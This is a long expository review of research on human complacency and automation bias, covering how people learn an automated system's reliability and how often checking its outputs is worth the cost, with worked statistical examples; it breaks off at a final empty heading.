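# How training and experience change people's reliance on automation

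## What complacency and overreliance are, and how they are measured

Automated systems watch aircraft engines, read electrocardiograms, check prescriptions and give advice on diagnosis, and in most of these jobs a person remains responsible for catching the system's mistakes. Research on how well people do this started largely in aviation and later spread to process control, medicine and AI. A system's reliability is the share of cases it gets right. Calibration is how closely a person's trust in the system, or reliance on it, matches that reliability. Overreliance means accepting outputs that the person should have rejected or checked, and under-reliance means rejecting or ignoring correct outputs. Before accepting an output, a person may verify it by comparing it with independent information.

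Training and experience could either increase or decrease people's reliance on automation. People who have worked with a system for a while know roughly how often it fails and where, so they should monitor it better. But they have also seen it succeed many times, and that familiarity may make them less alert.

### Where the two claims come from

*Automation bias* (Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt, 2011) reviews 74 studies selected from 13,821 papers, with a focus on healthcare. The review is also a chapter of a doctoral thesis, *Automation Bias and Prescribing Decision Support* (Goddard, 2012). The chapter suggests that experience may "familiarise users with baseline reliability" and so reduce complacency. But a few lines later it reports that experience with a specific system lowered monitoring performance, because "familiarity led to desensitisation and habituation effects".

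Goddard offers the remark about baseline reliability tentatively, as a proposed mechanism. The remark about desensitisation is based on a single dissertation. Bailey (2004), in *The Effects of Operator Trust, Complacency Potential, and Task Complexity on Monitoring*, had participants fly a simulated aircraft by hand while they watched a display for failures. By Goddard's tabulation, the first experiment used 32 students, two levels of reliability, three sessions and three kinds of display, and the students detected 51.7% of failures with the more reliable system against 66.7% with the less reliable one. In the second experiment, nine students encountered a single automation failure over three sessions. Detection in the highly reliable condition kept falling as experience with the system grew. Bailey therefore observed a decline in monitoring directly, though in a small group of students.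 Desensitisation could explain the decline, but boredom or a deliberate shift of effort to the flying task would produce the same pattern.

PSQH's *Understanding of Human Over-Reliance on Technology*, a later summary in a trade publication on patient safety, says that familiarity can lead to desensitisation, which may cause clinicians to doubt their instincts and accept inaccurate information from the technology. It credits the claim to Goddard and colleagues, but the thesis's passage on experience doesn't mention self-doubt. The closest finding is a separate one on confidence from Dreiseitl and Binder, whom Goddard cites. Physicians in their study changed their diagnosis in 24% of the cases where a decision support system disagreed with them, and did so less often when they had been confident to begin with. Nobody in that study became less confident through familiarity. Long use of a system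 may erode people's faith in their own judgement, but the review does not establish that it does.

Research on alarms uses desensitisation in another sense, to mean a dulled response after many false warnings. A nurse who ignores an alarm because many earlier ones were false is relying on the automation too little, at least at that moment, whereas Bailey's students relied on it too much. False alarms don't always dull the response, however. *The Effect of Informing Participants of the Response Bias* describes an experiment with an automated target detector in which users who did not know its false alarm rate became more willing to report a mine when the detector gave many false alarms, even though mines were no more common. Users who knew the rate hardly changed how readily they reported mines.

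"Experience" also has several meanings. Eight papers in Goddard's review connect it with overreliance, and most of those with reassuring results concern experience at the task, such as years of clinical practice, which gives people something to compare the advice with. Bailey's result concerns time spent with one system that seldom failed. A senior physician in the first week with a new diagnostic aid has plenty of task experience but no experience with that system. Goddard found that automated advice was more likely to mislead people new to a task, but that it could mislead experienced people too.

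### Complacency, automation bias and the errors they lead to

The most widely used account of complacency comes from a review by Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010). As Merritt, Ako-Brew and colleagues (2019), in *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential*, restate it, definitions of complacency agree on three features:

- a human operator monitors an automated system;
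- the operator monitors less often than some optimal or normative rate;
- this shortfall leads to failures of performance, such as a missed or late response.

Automation complacency is checking a system less often than its failure rate and the stakes justify. It is difficult to measure mostly because researchers must first establish how often a person should check. Someone who checks one output in fifty may be complacent with one system and overcautious with another, and an observer cannot tell which without knowing the system's reliability. Goddard found that studies of clinical decision support rarely stated reliability, so many of the reported errors show that people followed bad advice, but not that they relied on the system more than was sensible.

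Complacency typically appears when people have other tasks to do. In an early experiment that Merritt and colleagues describe, the automation's reliability affected monitoring when operators had several tasks, but not when monitoring was their only task. People shift their attention to the manual work because the automated work usually gets done without them.

Automation bias is using an automated cue instead of searching for and weighing evidence oneself. It can lead to omission errors, in which a person fails to act because the automation gave no warning, and commission errors, in which a person follows automated advice that is wrong. An example of commission error occurred in the 2003 Iraq War, when the US Army's Patriot missile system shot down a British Tornado and an American F/A-18, killing three aircrew. According to *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?*, the operators had followed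 its threat classification despite having seen that the system was unreliable.

Writers do not use these labels uniformly. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* applies the same pair of definitions to AI advice, but Merritt and colleagues describe an omission as a failure to act on an accurate signal, which would include cases where the automation did give its warning. Some researchers instead divide behaviour by what the automation is indicating. Goddard reports that Dixon used "reliance" for what people do when the system indicates that all is well and "compliance" for what they do when it calls for action. In these terms, too much reliance leads to omissions and too much compliance leads to commissions. The rates of the two errors can differ sharply. Mosier and colleagues found 55% omissions and no commissions in one aviation study, while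 Skitka and colleagues found more commissions than omissions in two studies.

How closely complacency and automation bias are related is partly an empirical question. A commission error may come from a person who never looked at the contrary evidence, which is complacency leading to a decision, or from one who looked and still sided with the machine. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* treats the two as overlapping, with attention central to both. According to its abstract, simple practice does not overcome complacency, and training or instructions do not prevent automation bias. Much of the later research on training is in effect a search for exceptions to these findings.

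### The dispute over the word

Sidney Dekker and Erik Hollnagel argued in *Human Factors and Folk Models* (2004) that complacency is a folk label, not a scientific term. They objected that it is explained by substituting other broad terms, such as overconfidence or self-satisfaction, instead of breaking the behaviour down into measurable parts. They also thought it could not be falsified. After an accident, an investigator finds that the crew missed something, infers that they were complacent, and then uses complacency to explain why they missed it.

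The charge of circularity is a serious one, and researchers who study complacency have conceded part of it. Merritt and colleagues call it "somewhat circular" to infer complacency only from an error that has already occurred. In 2008, Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens replied to Dekker and Hollnagel, mainly to defend the related concepts of trust, mental workload and situation awareness. They argued that these concepts are distinct from performance and have their own behavioural and physiological measures. Complacency can be defended in a similar way, by measuring how often people check the system before anything has gone wrong and comparing that with the rate its reliability would justify.

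This answers the objection where such a comparison is possible. It also implies that a person can miss failures without being complacent, which accident reports tend to overlook. If the right policy is to check half of a system's outputs, a person who follows it perfectly will still miss about half of the failures. An investigator who knows only that a failure got through cannot tell this person from a negligent one, so the objection still holds for much of what people write about complacency after accidents.

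### Two laboratory tasks

Much of the experimental evidence comes from two simulations. The Multi-Attribute Task Battery, which NASA developed, imitates a pilot's workload. In the version common in complacency research, the participant uses a joystick to hold a drifting cursor on target, switches pumps on and off to keep fuel tanks at the right level, and monitors a set of engine gauges. An automated routine normally detects and corrects deviations on the gauges, but it occasionally misses one, and the participant has to notice and step in. Because the automation gives no advice, the typical mistake is an omission.

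AutoCAMS, the other simulation, resembles a control room. *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch, 2012) describes version 2.0, in which a life-support system regulates oxygen, nitrogen, carbon dioxide, temperature and humidity in a space capsule. Nine malfunctions can occur, including a blocked valve, a leaking valve and a defective sensor. When one occurs, a master alarm turns red, a clock starts, and the participant must identify the cause and choose a repair order from a menu. The repair takes 60 seconds, during which the participant controls the affected subsystem by hand. If the repair order was wrong, the alarm stays red and manual control continues. The participant also has two side tasks, one of which is to record the carbon dioxide value every 60 seconds.

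Participants can do all this unaided or with a diagnostic aid. The simplest version of the aid names the fault. A fuller version also lists the actions to take, and the fullest carries them out once the participant confirms. The task is useful for studying overreliance because the evidence for or against a diagnosis is hidden until the participant asks for it. Tank levels, flow meters and history graphs each appear for ten seconds after a mouse click. Most faults have a distinctive pattern, so checking two to four specific parameters is enough to confirm or refute the aid's diagnosis, although the most complex faults also require the participant to intervene in the system. The experimenters therefore know which clicks are needed to verify a diagnosis completely and can count how many of them each person made.

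Manzey's group at the Berlin Institute of Technology used this task to study failure training, in which trainees experience deliberate automation failures, and found that trainees checked more thoroughly afterwards. The participants in such studies are usually engineering students who have learned the system in the laboratory, and their mistakes can't harm a patient or their careers. The first experiment of 2012, for example, used 56 engineering students aged 20 to 31.

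### What the measures record

For the Multi-Attribute Task Battery, the usual measure is the share of automation failures that the participant detects, sometimes along with the time taken to detect them. This share means little unless it is compared with a baseline, most naturally the share detected by the same person, or a similar one, monitoring by hand. Merritt and colleagues cite an experiment in which people detected more failures when the automation was less reliable, but even with low-reliability automation they did worse than people with no automation. Some laboratories also use eye tracking. Operators who missed automation errors looked less at the relevant part of the screen than those who caught them, which supports the attentional account. But people still missed failures when the gauges were moved to the centre of the display, so having the gauges in view was evidently not enough.

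The main measure in AutoCAMS is the share of necessary parameters that a person checks before accepting a diagnosis. Someone who checks two of the three parameters that a fault requires scores 67%. Researchers can calculate this score on every trial, including those where the aid is right. It also appears to predict whether people will follow the aid when it is wrong. In an experiment by Bahner, Hüper and Manzey with 24 students, which Goddard summarises, five people followed a false diagnosis. Over the previous nine faults, the people who later detected the false diagnosis had checked a considerably higher share of the relevant information than these five, and had taken almost twice as long to identify each fault.

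A click, however, shows only that the information was on the screen. Manzey and colleagues distinguish three routes to a commission error: incomplete checking, discounting contrary information that the person has noticed, and a "looking-but-not-seeing" effect, in which the person opens the right parameter but doesn't take in what it shows. The share of parameters checked is a good measure of incomplete checking, but it misses the other two routes, because a participant can open every parameter and still authorise the wrong repair.

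Commission errors are the most direct evidence of harm, and their frequency varies a great deal. In two earlier AutoCAMS studies that Manzey and colleagues review, 21% and 75% of participants made one. In medicine, Goddard pooled four studies in which some clinicians saw erroneous computer advice and others worked without it. Those who saw the advice made the corresponding error in 231 of 427 decisions (54%), against 172 of 407 (42%) in the control groups. The relative increase in the pooled analysis was 26% (95% confidence interval 11% to 44%). Because clinicians often make the same errors without the advice, the raw share of bad advice "followed" exaggerates its influence.

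A stricter measure counts only the cases where a person had the right answer, saw wrong advice and changed to a wrong answer. Goddard calls these negative consultations. In four studies they made up 6% to 11% of cases. One of the four, by Friedman and colleagues, also counted changes from a wrong answer to a right one. These occurred in 12% of cases, compared with 6% for negative consultations, so the system did more good than harm even though it regularly misled people.

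### Why trust ratings are not enough

The easiest measure is to ask people how much they trust the system, and trust is related to behaviour. In Bailey's experiments, trust rose with reliability, and monitoring fell as trust rose. But measuring trust is no substitute for measuring behaviour, because behaviour can change when trust does not. Biros and colleagues put 40 military graduates through a simulated air-control task with high or low trust in the automation and high or low workload. Goddard reports that among those with low trust, a heavier workload led to slightly more use of the automation, even though they did not trust it more.

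Questionnaires about general attitudes do worse. A widely used scale from 1993 is meant to measure "complacency potential", a person's general tendency to monitor too little, with items such as whether they feel safer depositing money at a cash machine than with a human teller. Merritt and colleagues gave that scale, several other trait measures and ten new items to 475 people online, then asked how often they would monitor automation in imagined situations. Only the new items about monitoring correlated significantly with the answers (−0.42, or about 18% of the variance). These answers were statements of intention, which are presumably easier to predict than what people do during a busy shift.

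Even an accurate trust rating doesn't show whether the trust is warranted, because that depends on how reliable the system is. A level of trust that suits a system that errs once in ten thousand cases is dangerous for one that errs once in ten. A training course that lowers ratings has made people more sceptical, but that doesn't help if they were already sceptical enough or if they doubt good and bad outputs alike.

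### Separating discrimination from suspicion

Signal detection theory distinguishes a user's ability to tell right outputs from wrong ones from the user's general suspicion. It assumes that each output gives the user some impression of suspiciousness. Wrong outputs look more suspicious than right ones on average, but the two distributions overlap. The user sets a threshold and rejects any output that exceeds it. The distance between the distributions measures the user's ability to discriminate, and the position of the threshold measures general suspicion. Either can change.

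The usual index of discrimination is d′ (d-prime), the distance between the averages of the two distributions in standard deviations. Let H be the share of wrong outputs that the user rejects and F the share of right outputs that the user rejects. If both distributions are normal with equal spread, then

d′ = z(H) − z(F),

where z converts a proportion into the corresponding point on the standard normal curve.

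Suppose a system produces 1,000 outputs, of which 50 are wrong, and a user rejects 20 of the wrong ones and 19 of the 950 right ones. H is then 40% and F is 2%, so d′ is −0.25 − (−2.05), or about 1.8. Now suppose that after training course A the user rejects 35 wrong outputs and 96 right ones, whereas after course B the user rejects 35 wrong outputs but still only 19 right ones.

| | Before training | After course A | After course B |
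|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong outputs rejected (of 50) | 20 (40%) | 35 (70%) | 35 (70%) |
| Right outputs rejected (of 950) | 19 (2%) | 96 (10%) | 19 (2%) |
| d′ | 1.8 | 1.8 | 2.6 |
| All mistaken decisions | 49 | 111 | 34 |
| Share of rejections that were justified | 51% | 27% | 65% |

A study that reported only the share of errors caught would rate the two courses as equal. But course A did not make people any better at telling errors from good outputs. It lowered their threshold for rejecting an output, so they caught 15 more errors but also rejected 77 more good outputs. That might be worthwhile where a missed error does more than about five times as much harm as a needless rejection, as it easily could in prescribing or aviation. Course B had a different effect, though, and a warning to "be careful" would probably produce the same result as course A without any training.

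Real studies seldom report enough to make this distinction, because many count only responses to wrong advice. Research on computer-aided detection in medical imaging is more useful here because it usually reports both sensitivity (the share of real abnormalities found) and specificity (the share of healthy cases correctly cleared). Goddard found four studies in which inaccurate computer output lowered both, so readers became worse at telling the cases apart. In another four, sensitivity rose and specificity fell, which a change of threshold alone could explain. Goddard also cites Ho and colleagues, who used signal detection analysis in a study of medication management and found older adults less sensitive to automation failures than younger ones. This is a difference in discrimination, which course B was supposed to improve.

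### The cost of studying a first failure

The first failure, meaning the first error a person meets after a run of correct performance by an automated aid, is often the event that matters most in practice. It is also the hardest to study, because each participant can experience it only once. Evidence on how far reliance drops afterwards is mixed, but participants then know that the aid can be wrong, so a later failure tests people with different experience. An experiment on first failures therefore yields a single yes-or-no result per person, namely whether they followed the wrong diagnosis.

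Data of this kind demand large samples. Say that 20% of untrained people commit a commission error at the first failure, close to the lower of the two AutoCAMS figures, and that a course cuts this to 5%. To have an 80% chance of detecting the improvement with an ordinary two-sided test at the 5% level, an experimenter needs

n = [1.96 × √(2 × 0.125 × 0.875) + 0.84 × √(0.20 × 0.80 + 0.05 × 0.95)]² ÷ (0.20 − 0.05)²,

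which comes to about 75 people in each group (0.125 is the average of the two error rates). A more conservative exact test would call for nearly 90. With 24 participants split evenly, as few as many of the published experiments have, the smallest difference to reach significance would be five errors against none, and a course that really cut the rate from 20% to 5% would produce a significant result only about one time in 25. So when a small experiment finds no effect of training on commission errors, it has told us almost nothing about whether there is one.

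Experimenters can get around this by letting the aid fail repeatedly. Goddard planned a study of prescribing with 20 scenarios and an aid that was right in 70% of them, so that each clinician would receive wrong advice six times, and calculated that 72 participants would be enough. This design is less realistic, because few people would keep using a prescribing aid that was wrong three times in ten, and those who did would have good reason to stay alert. Experimenters can instead keep the aid highly reliable and measure checking on all the trials before it fails, which gives many observations per person and still lets them measure the response to a first failure. Most of the AutoCAMS findings on training come from this second method, so they are statistically much stronger on whether people check the aid than on whether checking protects them when it fails.

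## How users learn a system's reliability, and how much checking it justifies

People can learn how reliable an automated system is from its outputs and from what a manufacturer, instructor or colleague tells them. Whether they then check sensibly depends on how accurate their estimate is and on how the harm from an error compares with the effort of a check.

### Estimating reliability from experience

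Users' estimates of a system's reliability can fail to rise and fall with the true figure, or they can follow the changes but be too high or too low. *The Influence of Exposure and Error Type on Estimates of Automation Reliability* (*Human Factors*, 2026) treats the first as a failure of sensitivity and the second as a separate failure of calibration. It varies how long people use a decision support system and how noticeable the system's errors are. It assumes that users are typically sensitive to reliability. Experiments in which users give an estimate after every output support this assumption and also show where calibration fails.

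Hutchinson, Strickland and colleagues (2022) ran three such experiments with undergraduates at the University of Western Australia, 240 of whom gave usable estimates. The students classified vessels on a maritime display, received a recommendation from an automated aid, accepted or rejected it, and then saw the correct answer. After each vessel they moved a slider to estimate how likely the aid was to get the next one right. In most conditions the aid's reliability changed without warning. In one, it alternated between 95% and 55% every 40 vessels.

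On average, the estimates moved towards the true reliability, but they lagged behind it and never fully reached it. They also depended heavily on the most recent output. An error lowered the next estimate, but the aid in these experiments made a fixed number of errors in each block of vessels, so an error made the next output slightly more likely to be correct.

The simplest model of this kind of learning is the delta rule. After each output the person shifts the estimate part of the way towards what has just happened:

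new estimate = old estimate + α × (outcome − old estimate).

The outcome is 1 if the aid was right and 0 if it was wrong, and α is a learning rate between 0 and 1. A later analysis fitted seven learning models, and a baseline with no learning, to each student's estimates. A model with two delta rules did best in seven of the eight experimental conditions. In this model, the person keeps a slow estimate and a fast one, and uses the slow one unless the two differ by more than a threshold, in which case they use the fast one.

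An error can therefore lower the person's reported estimate sharply for only one output. For example, with a slow rate of 0.05, a fast rate of 0.5 and a threshold of 30 percentage points (illustrative values, not the fitted ones), an error takes the slow estimate from 95% to 90% and the fast one from 95% to 48%. The gap exceeds the threshold, so the person reports 48%. After one correct output, the fast estimate rises to 74% and the gap falls below the threshold, so the person reports the slow estimate, now 91%.

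A person who learns like this also gains less from long experience than one might expect. Old outputs fade from the estimate, so with a rate of 0.05 the slow estimate is only about as precise as an average over 39 outputs, even after years of use. If the true reliability is 95%, the estimate is typically off by three or four percentage points, too much to distinguish 95% from 98%. But fading also lets people react to change. Someone who instead weighted 1,000 past outputs equally, 990 of them correct, would still put the system at about 97% after 50 more outputs, half of them wrong.

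People also differ a good deal in how they learn. For 83% of the students, one of the models fitted clearly better than the others. Among these students, a delta rule fitted best for 26% to 61%, depending on the condition, and the baseline model, which assumes no learning, fitted best for 7% to 47%. Some of the students best fitted by the baseline may not have been trying.

The most important limit on these results is that the students saw the right answer every time. At work, people often learn that an output was wrong only if they check it or if something goes wrong later, and some errors are easier to notice than others. In *Detecting automation failures in a simulated supervisory control environment* (2019), 96 people monitored several automated displays at once and overlooked the automation's misses about 2.5 times as often as its false alarms. Misses are harder to notice because, without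 an alarm, the screen looks normal. Users will therefore tend to undercount misses, which are the errors that lead to omissions.

People may give too much weight to the errors they notice. According to *Decision-making efficiency with aided information*, decision makers often underestimate the reliability of imperfect automation, perhaps because they expected it to be perfect and are disappointed by every error. The two biases have opposite effects, and which is stronger probably depends on how visible the errors are. In an experiment with 68 people and a collision avoidance aid for drones, researchers made misses and false alarms equally noticeable, and trust fell by similar amounts for both.

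### What a run without errors proves

Even a person with a perfect memory and no biases would learn little from a short clean record. If a system errs with probability p on each output, and errors are independent, the chance of n correct outputs in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. The usual 95% upper bound on the error rate is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

After 20 correct outputs and no errors, the 95% upper confidence bound on a system's error rate is about 14%. A system that got one output in seven wrong would still produce 20 correct outputs in a row almost 5% of the time. After 200 correct outputs and no errors, the bound is 1.5%. For long runs without errors, it is close to 3/n, where n is the number of outputs, so showing that the error rate is below one in a thousand takes about 3,000 correct outputs in a row.

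The same arithmetic explains why colleagues can disagree about a system that is equally reliable for all of them. Suppose it errs 1% of the time and each person uses it 100 times. About 37% of them will see no errors, another 37% will see one, and the remaining 26% will see two or more. The first group has good reason to think the system never errs, and some of the last group will think it errs several times as often as it does. Pooling their records would give a much better estimate than any of them could form alone.

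These figures assume that the user would have noticed every error. If someone checks one output in ten, and a check catches 80% of errors, each use has a 0.08 × p chance of revealing an error, where p is the system's error rate. After 200 uses with no known error, the upper bound on p is then about 19%, not 1.5%. People who stop checking also stop learning how reliable the system is, and their record will show fewer errors than before, whatever the actual error rate.

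A change in reliability is even harder to notice. *Psychometric Characterization of Silent Reliability Degradation Detection in Automated Decision Aids* reanalyses an experiment by Tan and colleagues (2026), in which 60 people used an aid that started at 75% or 90% reliability and then lost 0, 5 or 10 percentage points without any alert. The reanalysis examines how likely people were to have reported a loss within 20, 40, 60, 80 or 100 trials. Even an observer who knows that the aid began at 90% and counts every error would often miss a small loss. If this observer raises the alarm at 16 or more errors in 100 trials, they would catch a fall to 80% about 87% of the time but a fall to 85% only about 43% of the time, and would raise a false alarm about 4% of the time with an unchanged aid. So an operator who misses a five-point loss within 100 trials may still have been paying close attention.

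### When someone states the reliability

People learn a system's reliability slowly from experience, so it seems natural to tell them what it is. Telling them is most useful when failures are too rare to learn from, and Bowden, Griffiths and colleagues (2023) tested that situation in *Detecting a Single Automation Failure*. Participants worked as simulated air traffic controllers with automation that detected and resolved conflicts between aircraft and failed only once. The experimenters told participants to expect either constant or variable reliability, and timed the failure to occur when expected reliability was high or low.

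Participants detected the failure more often when it occurred at a time when they expected the automation to be less reliable. They had not yet seen the automation fail, so the instructions must have produced the difference. Experience also affected trust, which rose with time on the task until the failure occurred. A growing run of successes may therefore weaken the effect of a warning given on the first day.

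A stated figure can also hinder learning. In *Don't Let Me Down*, participants started with low, high or neutral expectations of a collision avoidance system that produced either false alarms or misses. Those with high expectations relied on it more at first and too much overall. Only the neutral group began to adjust its behaviour to the type of error the system made. This is a reason to be as careful about introducing a system with dire warnings as with praise.

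Telling people how reliable a system is sometimes has no visible effect. Drivers in *Impact of Device Reliability and Route Exposure on Navigational Performance* used a navigation aid after being told that its reliability was high or low. The stated reliability made no significant difference to any measure of driving performance, while repeating the task improved performance. But the measures included speed, distance and time stopped, and a driver might rely on an aid more or less without any of these changing much.

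Telling users how reliable a system is has worked better when the figure is accurate and bears directly on the decision. Walliser and colleagues (2016) had people supervise four drones that classified targets as enemy or friendly. Those who knew how often the classifier was right chose more appropriate strategies and performed better. In another target-detection experiment, people rated an aid more favourably when they knew its reliability. This is an improvement only if they had been underrating the aid, which would fit the pattern of people judging imperfect automation too harshly.

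### When one output is worth checking

Knowing the error rate doesn't settle how much to check. Let p be the probability that an output is wrong, L the loss if a wrong output gets through, d the chance that a check catches the error, and c the cost of the check. A person who accepts the output without checking can expect to lose p × L. A person who checks pays c and still loses L when the output is wrong and the check fails to catch it, for a total of c + p × (1 − d) × L. Checking is the cheaper course when

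p × d × L > c.

Suppose a check takes 2 minutes and catches 80% of errors, and an undetected error adds 300 minutes of later work. Checking then saves time on average if the error rate is above 2 ÷ (0.8 × 300), or 0.83%. It is therefore worth checking every output of a system that is 99% reliable, but none from one that is 99.5% reliable. If an error would add 3,000 minutes, the threshold falls to 0.083%, and it is worth checking every output even when the system is 99.9% reliable. Users therefore need to know how much work an error would cause, as well as how reliable the system is, before they decide to stop checking.

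The rule leaves out the harm a check can do. If checking leads the user to reject 2% of correct outputs, and redoing each takes 10 minutes, the threshold rises slightly, to about 0.92%. These mistaken rejections matter more when users are generally suspicious than when they can tell good outputs from bad.

People tend to neglect d. A check is worth little if its source fails along with the automation. *The Impact of Lower Degree Automation Reliability on Higher Degree Automation Failure* (2025) examined this in simulated air traffic control, where participants had a more extensive automated system and a simpler one side by side. Providing both could help when the more extensive system failed and the simpler one stayed reliable, but it could do harm if both failed. A user who compares two systems that share a fault will take their agreement as confirmation, believing that d is high when it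 is close to zero.

Deciding whether to use an aid is separate from deciding when to check it. *Decision-making efficiency with aided information* cites a threshold of roughly 70% to 75% reliability, below which people may do worse with an aid than without one. An aid that is 95% reliable can therefore be well worth using and still need a check on every output.

With the threshold at 0.83%, a new user would need to check about 360 outputs without finding an error before the 95% upper bound on the error rate fell below it. That standard is cautious, and the rule itself uses the expected error rate, which depends on what the user believed at the start. If the user began by treating every error rate as equally likely, the expected rate after n outputs without an error is 1 ÷ (n + 2), which falls below 0.83% after 119 outputs. Both figures assume that the checks would have caught every error.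 Good prior evidence, such as a trial on similar cases, would reduce the number of checks needed.

Users also learn about the system from each check, a benefit the formula does not count. It is therefore worth continuing to check somewhat past the threshold, and making occasional spot checks after that in case the reliability changes. Otherwise, when outputs look the same to the user, the rule is to check all of them or none. Checking a random half makes sense mainly for learning about the system, or when there isn't time to check them all.

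### How often to look at a running process

Monitoring an engine or a chemical plant raises a different problem, since there is no single output to accept or reject. The operator has to decide how long to leave between looks. Let each look cost c, let failures occur at a rate of λ per minute, and let an undetected failure cost k per minute. If the operator looks every T minutes, looking costs c/T per minute. A failure begins on average halfway between two looks and so goes unnoticed for T/2 minutes, which adds an average cost of λkT/2 per minute. The total is

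C = c/T + λkT/2.

A longer interval reduces the first term and increases the second. Setting the derivative to zero gives the interval at which the total is lowest:

T = √(2c/(λk)).

If each check loses 0.1 units of value, failures come once in 1,000 minutes and each minute of undetected failure loses 2 units, the best interval between checks is √(0.2 ÷ 0.002) = 10 minutes. With a quarter of the failure rate, it doubles to 20 minutes. Because of the square root, users should reduce their checking more slowly than the failure rate falls, so if a system fails a hundred times less often, they should still check it a tenth as often.

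A check can also miss a failure. If each one has only an 80% chance of revealing it, some failures last through several checks, and the best interval between checks in the example shortens from 10 minutes to about 8.

The total cost changes little when the checking interval is close to the best one. If checking every 10 minutes is ideal, checking every 20 minutes raises the total cost by 25%, and so does checking every 5 minutes. Rough estimates of reliability are therefore good enough for choosing an interval. An operator who puts the failure rate at four times its true value, or at a quarter of it, will choose an interval that is off by a factor of two, which adds only that 25%. Errors of a factor of a hundred are more serious. An operator who had seen no failures and concluded that there would never be any would stop checking, and the cost of a failure would then have no limit.

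### Whether a missed failure shows complacency

An operator who checks a display at the best interval will still miss some faults, just as a person who rightly checks only some of a system's outputs will miss some errors. If the interval is 10 minutes and a fault shows on the display for only 2 minutes, the operator will see one fault in five.

Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki argued in 2000 that operators should be called complacent only if there is evidence that they checked the system less often than the best schedule required. *Complacency*, an Aerossurance article on how safety investigations use the concept, quotes their view that accusing operators of complacency amounts to blaming "the operator for failure to detect signals".

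Bagheri and Jamieson (2004) tested the argument in *A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments*. They worked out the best way to divide attention in a flight simulation with several tasks, one of them automated, and then scored how participants in an earlier experiment had actually divided theirs. Participants whose automation was constantly and highly reliable monitored less efficiently, as the complacency account would predict. But they became more efficient over time, whereas they should have become less efficient if a run of successes had been lulling them. Bagheri and Jamieson concluded that complacency did not fit this pattern as the explanation of poor monitoring.

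Their model also implied that the best strategy was the same whatever the automation's reliability, which seems to contradict the square-root formula. The difference may lie in what happens to a fault that nobody notices. The formula assumes that the fault persists and its cost keeps growing. Suppose instead that each fault stays visible for w seconds and costs a fixed amount L if nobody sees it in that time. Looking every T seconds, where T is at least w, catches a share w/T of the faults, so the cost per second is

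c/T + λL(1 − w/T) = λL + (c − λLw)/T.

If λLw is greater than c, shortening the interval T between looks helps until T reaches w. At that point the operator sees every fault, and looking more often adds nothing. The best interval is therefore w whenever the failure rate λ is high enough to make monitoring worthwhile. The operator would then check a highly reliable system as often as an unreliable one, unless the reliable system failed too rarely to justify any monitoring.

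The standard for judging a monitor depends on the structure of the task. In *Detecting automation failures in a simulated supervisory control environment*, 96 people watched displays with reliabilities of 70%, 85% and 95%. Eye tracking showed that they spread their attention about equally, and they detected failures about equally well on all three. By the square-root formula, the least reliable display should have received about 2.4 times as many looks as the most reliable one, but an equal division could be right if each fault is visible for a limited time. People seem able to adjust to the reliability of a single system, though ranking several displays against each other may be harder. In a comparison of alarm systems that missed some events, the group with the least reliable system (68.75%) put more effort into monitoring for itself.

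There is also some evidence that infrequent monitoring is not purely rational. It is usually defended on the grounds that people use the attention they save for something else. In the experiment by Bowden and colleagues, automation reduced the workload that participants reported, but they performed no better on the tasks that were not automated and felt more disengaged. At least some of the attention they saved did not go into other work.

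Optimal models face an objection similar to the charge of circularity against complacency. The best interval depends on c and k, but participants in a simulation rarely know what a look or a missed failure is supposed to cost. An analyst who chooses these values afterwards can make almost any behaviour look optimal. For example, looking every 40 minutes instead of every 10 is optimal if a look costs sixteen times as much as the analyst had assumed. A fair test would fix the costs in advance and tell participants what they are, for example by paying them accordingly.

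### Knowing when the automation is weak

The rule for single outputs uses the probability that the particular output is wrong, which may differ greatly from the system's average error rate. An electrocardiogram program might be very accurate on clean recordings and inaccurate on noisy ones. A user who knows only the program's average error rate has to treat its results for both kinds of recording alike.

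Knowing where errors are likely to occur can save a lot of time. Suppose that 1,000 outputs have an average error rate of 1% and, as before, a check takes 2 minutes, an undetected error loses 300 minutes, and a check has an 80% chance of catching an error. Suppose also that eight of the ten expected errors fall among 100 difficult cases that users can recognise (an error rate of 8%), and two among the other 900 (0.22%). Only the difficult cases are above the 0.83% threshold at which checking starts to save time.

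| Policy | Minutes spent checking | Errors that get through | Total cost in minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check nothing | 0 | 10 | 3,000 |
| Check everything | 2,000 | 2 | 2,600 |
| Check only the difficult cases | 200 | 3.6 | 1,280 |

A user who knows only that the average error rate is 1% should check everything, since that is above the threshold for checking. This saves just 13% compared with checking nothing, while checking only the difficult cases saves 57%. But checking only the difficult cases lets more errors through, so a manager who judged people only by the errors they missed would prefer the worse policy of checking everything.

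This may be why Bowden and colleagues' instructions worked. When expected reliability varied, participants knew when failures were more likely and could save their closest attention for those times. With a single reliability figure for the whole session, they would have known how concerned to be overall, but not when to watch more closely.

Users learn the two halves of this knowledge from experience at very different speeds. If the system errs on 8% of difficult cases, a user who checks carefully has a better than even chance of finding an error within the first nine. To establish from experience alone that the error rate on easy cases is below the threshold, the user would need the same 360 or so error-free outputs as before, all on easy cases. Users can be expected to find a system's worst weaknesses themselves, but they need someone else's data to know where they can safely stop checking.

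How well people can learn such patterns also depends on the patterns themselves. Bansal and colleagues (2019) studied users' mental models of an AI system's "error boundary", the combination of features that marks the cases it gets wrong. How well the person and the system performed together depended on how simple the boundary was to describe and whether the system failed every time in the cases it marked or only sometimes. A person can remember and use the rule "it fails on noisy recordings", but not a rule that combines five features and holds a third of the time, even if the second rule predicts errors more accurately.

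When a system's pattern of reliability is too complicated to teach, the system can display a confidence estimate for each case. McGuirl and Sarter (2006) found that such estimates helped users calibrate their trust. The estimates need to be well calibrated to be useful, because users will be less likely to check wrong outputs that are shown with high confidence. Few studies have looked separately at how confidence scores affect the acceptance of correct and of incorrect advice.

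Users who rely on this kind of knowledge are also at risk if it goes out of date. In the example above, a software update might raise the error rate on the easy cases from 0.22% to 8%, and someone who never checked those cases could find out only from the damage the errors caused. Spot-checking 45 of the 900 easy cases, chosen at random, takes only another 90 minutes and gives about a 95% chance of catching at least one error after such a change.

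## How familiarity turns into overreliance

Most checks of a reliable system find nothing wrong, and most skipped checks do no harm. Long-term users see both outcomes often, and each gives them a reason to check less.

### How skipping checks becomes a habit

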